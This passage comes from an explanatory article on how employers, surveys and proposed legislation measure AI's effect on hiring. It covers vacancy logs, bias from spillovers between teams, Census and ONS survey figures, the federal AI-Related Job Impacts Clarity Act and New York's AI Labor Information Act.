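The procedure above takes fairly little staff time, about five weeks of one person's work at the company with 1,000 staff. In each of three rounds, 200 people would answer ten one-minute questions, which comes to 100 hours. Sixty vacancy decisions at 15 minutes each would take 15 hours, and an analyst might need two weeks. Employers will still complain about the work involved. The Business Council of New York State, in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, opposes the state's reporting bill and calls the annual report it would require "intensive".

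Delaying the tool could cost far more. If it saves 3% of working time, the Danish average, then withholding it from 500 people for six months wastes the equivalent of 15 full-time staff over that period. An employer that has to train teams in turn anyway loses nothing by choosing the order at random. One that could give everyone the tool immediately has to weigh the lost time against what an experiment would show. If the tool is cheap and plainly works, the employer may reasonably skip the experiment and keep only the log.

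Managers can also record whatever reason suits them, and recording it at the time helps only a little. The time sample is a better check. It would cast doubt on a manager's claim that AI writes the letters if letters still take 19% of the team's time, or on any credit given to AI in a team that hardly uses it. The comparison between groups is too imprecise to catch a modest exaggeration, but it would expose a manager who blamed AI for every empty post when teams still waiting for AI had cut hiring just as much. Bonuses for "posts saved by AI" would make the log unreliable by rewarding managers for crediting AI.

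Surveillance is a more serious objection, but the employer doesn't need to record names. For the comparison, it is enough to survey ten people anonymously from each team of 50 for two weeks at a time and report the results only by group. Software can count users without storing what they type. Staff should see the questions and the results.

Effects that spread between teams are harder to deal with because they can bias the answer in either direction. Suppose the first group left posts empty, and the company moved the budget for three of them to the waiting teams, which hired three extra people. Without AI, the waiting teams would have made 22 hires instead of 25, so the general slowdown reduced hiring by eight in each group, and AI reduced it by a further seven in the first group. Across the company, AI reduced hiring by only four, because other teams made three of those hires, but the simple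 comparison still gives ten.

The bias reverses if staff whom AI has made surplus fill vacancies in the waiting teams. Those teams then recruit fewer outsiders, which makes the slowdown look worse than it is and the estimate of AI's effect too small. The company can correct for both biases by logging transfers and moved budgets. It can also randomise whole departments, which share less work and money than neighbouring teams, but then it has fewer units to compare.

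### What official surveys ask

Employers can compare themselves with others through official surveys, though these measure AI use much better than its effects. The Business Trends and Outlook Survey has a sample of about 1.2 million US businesses. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026), each is asked to respond every 12 weeks for a year. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of businesses were using AI, as were 37% of those with at least 250 employees.

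Estimates of AI use in other surveys range from 18% to 78% (Federal Reserve, 2026). The lower figure is the share of firms using AI in the Census Bureau's survey. The higher one comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty and is weighted by employment, so a firm with 1,000 staff counts for more than one with ten. Weighting explains part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that the Census Bureau's figure rises from 18% to 32% when weighted by employment. Most of the rest must come from who is surveyed and how the question is worded. A company that wants a benchmark has to measure its AI use the same way as the survey it compares itself with, and a claim that "most firms" use AI can be true or false depending on the measure.

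Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) also asks businesses about jobs. Its *Business insights and impact on the UK economy* (2026) put AI use at about 25% of businesses in late December 2025, up 15 percentage points since September 2023. Of the businesses using AI, 4% said it had reduced their overall headcount, according to Caithness Business (2026), which reproduces the bulletin. By June 2026, about 35% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI, according to the ONS. The Next Web reported in July that the share of AI users with a reduced headcount was still 4%.

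ITPro's *UK firms are automating roles* gives the rest of the answers. Only about 1% of businesses said AI had increased their headcount, and around half reported no change. Perhaps four in ten chose none of these answers. Some of them probably didn't know, which would be reasonable for a business that keeps no vacancy log.

The ONS question also misses a hiring shortfall in any firm that is still growing. A firm that grew from 100 staff to 105, but would have reached 115 without AI, has seen no decrease. It would be more useful to survey firms about AI and then check their hiring in official records. Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center, a think tank at George Mason University, told a Senate hearing in July that the government should link businesses' survey answers to their hiring and wages, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026).

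The Census Bureau can already do this with its Annual Business Survey, which covers about 300,000 firms. The National Academies describe the survey as valuable but not very timely. The results would help researchers more than individual employers, who still couldn't tell how much of their own shortfall AI caused.

### The proposed AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

Two bills, one before the U.S. Congress and one in New York, would require employers to estimate AI's effect themselves. The federal bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would cover listed companies and federal agencies, but not state or city governments. The Secretary of Labor would have 180 days to write rules on which unlisted companies must also report. Employers would file within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and the Labor Department would publish the data within 60 days of the same date. The bill sets no penalty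 for failing to file.

The Act would count layoffs and unfilled posts that are "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating the work, but it doesn't define "substantially". Jobs cut in anticipation of AI might not qualify, since AI has not yet replaced any work. The Act would also exclude contractors and jobs outside the United States, because it covers only the employer's own US positions.

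An unfilled post counts only if somebody held it in the previous quarter. This rule leaves out planned new posts and also rewards companies that delay their decisions. If someone leaves in February and the company decides in May not to replace them, it has to report the post. If it decides in August, the post never appears in a report, because it stood empty throughout the previous quarter.

Kertai (2025), in *The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act Will Only Create Confusion*, argues that AI is usually one part of a wider change in how people work, so companies can't say which job losses it caused and their answers will be inconsistent. He also argues that no firm wants to appear on a public list of AI layoffs, and that the Act would duplicate the federal layoff survey and WARN notices. He is right that the causes are hard to separate, and New York's empty checkboxes support his point that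 firms don't want to be listed. The duplication argument is weak because neither source counts posts that an employer decided not to fill. Kertai would prefer better surveys and measures of how AI changes tasks, such as completion times and error rates. An employer that followed the first two steps above would have much of that information.

*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from the AI policy research centre GovAI, leaves open whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. A rival bill, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, would rely more on the government's own surveys, to which Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper want to add questions on AI. Employers would share data on adoption voluntarily, but the bill would keep the weakest part of the present system, the requirement to disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

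The Clarity Act has not become law. The Senate version went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions in November 2025. wtfvote.us' *To require reports regarding artificial intelligence-related job impacts* lists the House version's latest action as referral to the Education and Workforce Committee in June 2026. Giella still described the Act as a bill on 3 December. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

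New York's AI Labor Information Act is closer to taking effect. The text published by the New York State Senate would require listed companies, and any business with more than 50 employees that operates in the state, to estimate each year how many staff AI had displaced, how many had lost or gained hours, and how many previously filled posts they had decided not to fill. These estimates would include changes that were only partly due to AI. A business that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day, which the state would waive or reduce if the business corrected the failure within 90 days.

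Suppose the 20-team company were listed and had its operations in New York, and every hire it didn't make would have replaced someone who left. Its report would differ under each system.

| System | Who answers | What the company would report |
|---|---|---|
| New York layoff notice | Private employers planning large layoffs | Nothing |
| ONS survey, if it were British | A sample of businesses | Whether AI had reduced headcount, without a number |
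| Clarity Act (proposed) | Listed companies and federal agencies, others by later rule | 6 unfilled posts, or 11 if anticipatory cuts count |
| AI Labor Information Act (passed, unsigned in August) | Listed companies and businesses with more than 50 staff | The same 6 to 11, plus any posts where AI was a minor reason |

These numbers come from the managers' log, so they are only as reliable as the managers. Neither bill would require a comparison group.

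The CHRO Association thinks Governor Hochul could plausibly veto the New York bill, since she has blocked other AI bills under pressure from business. If she signs it, the first reports would be due on 1 March 2027 and cover calendar year 2026, according to the law firm Thompson Coburn. Employers that kept no log in 2026 would have to reconstruct that year's vacancy decisions from memory.
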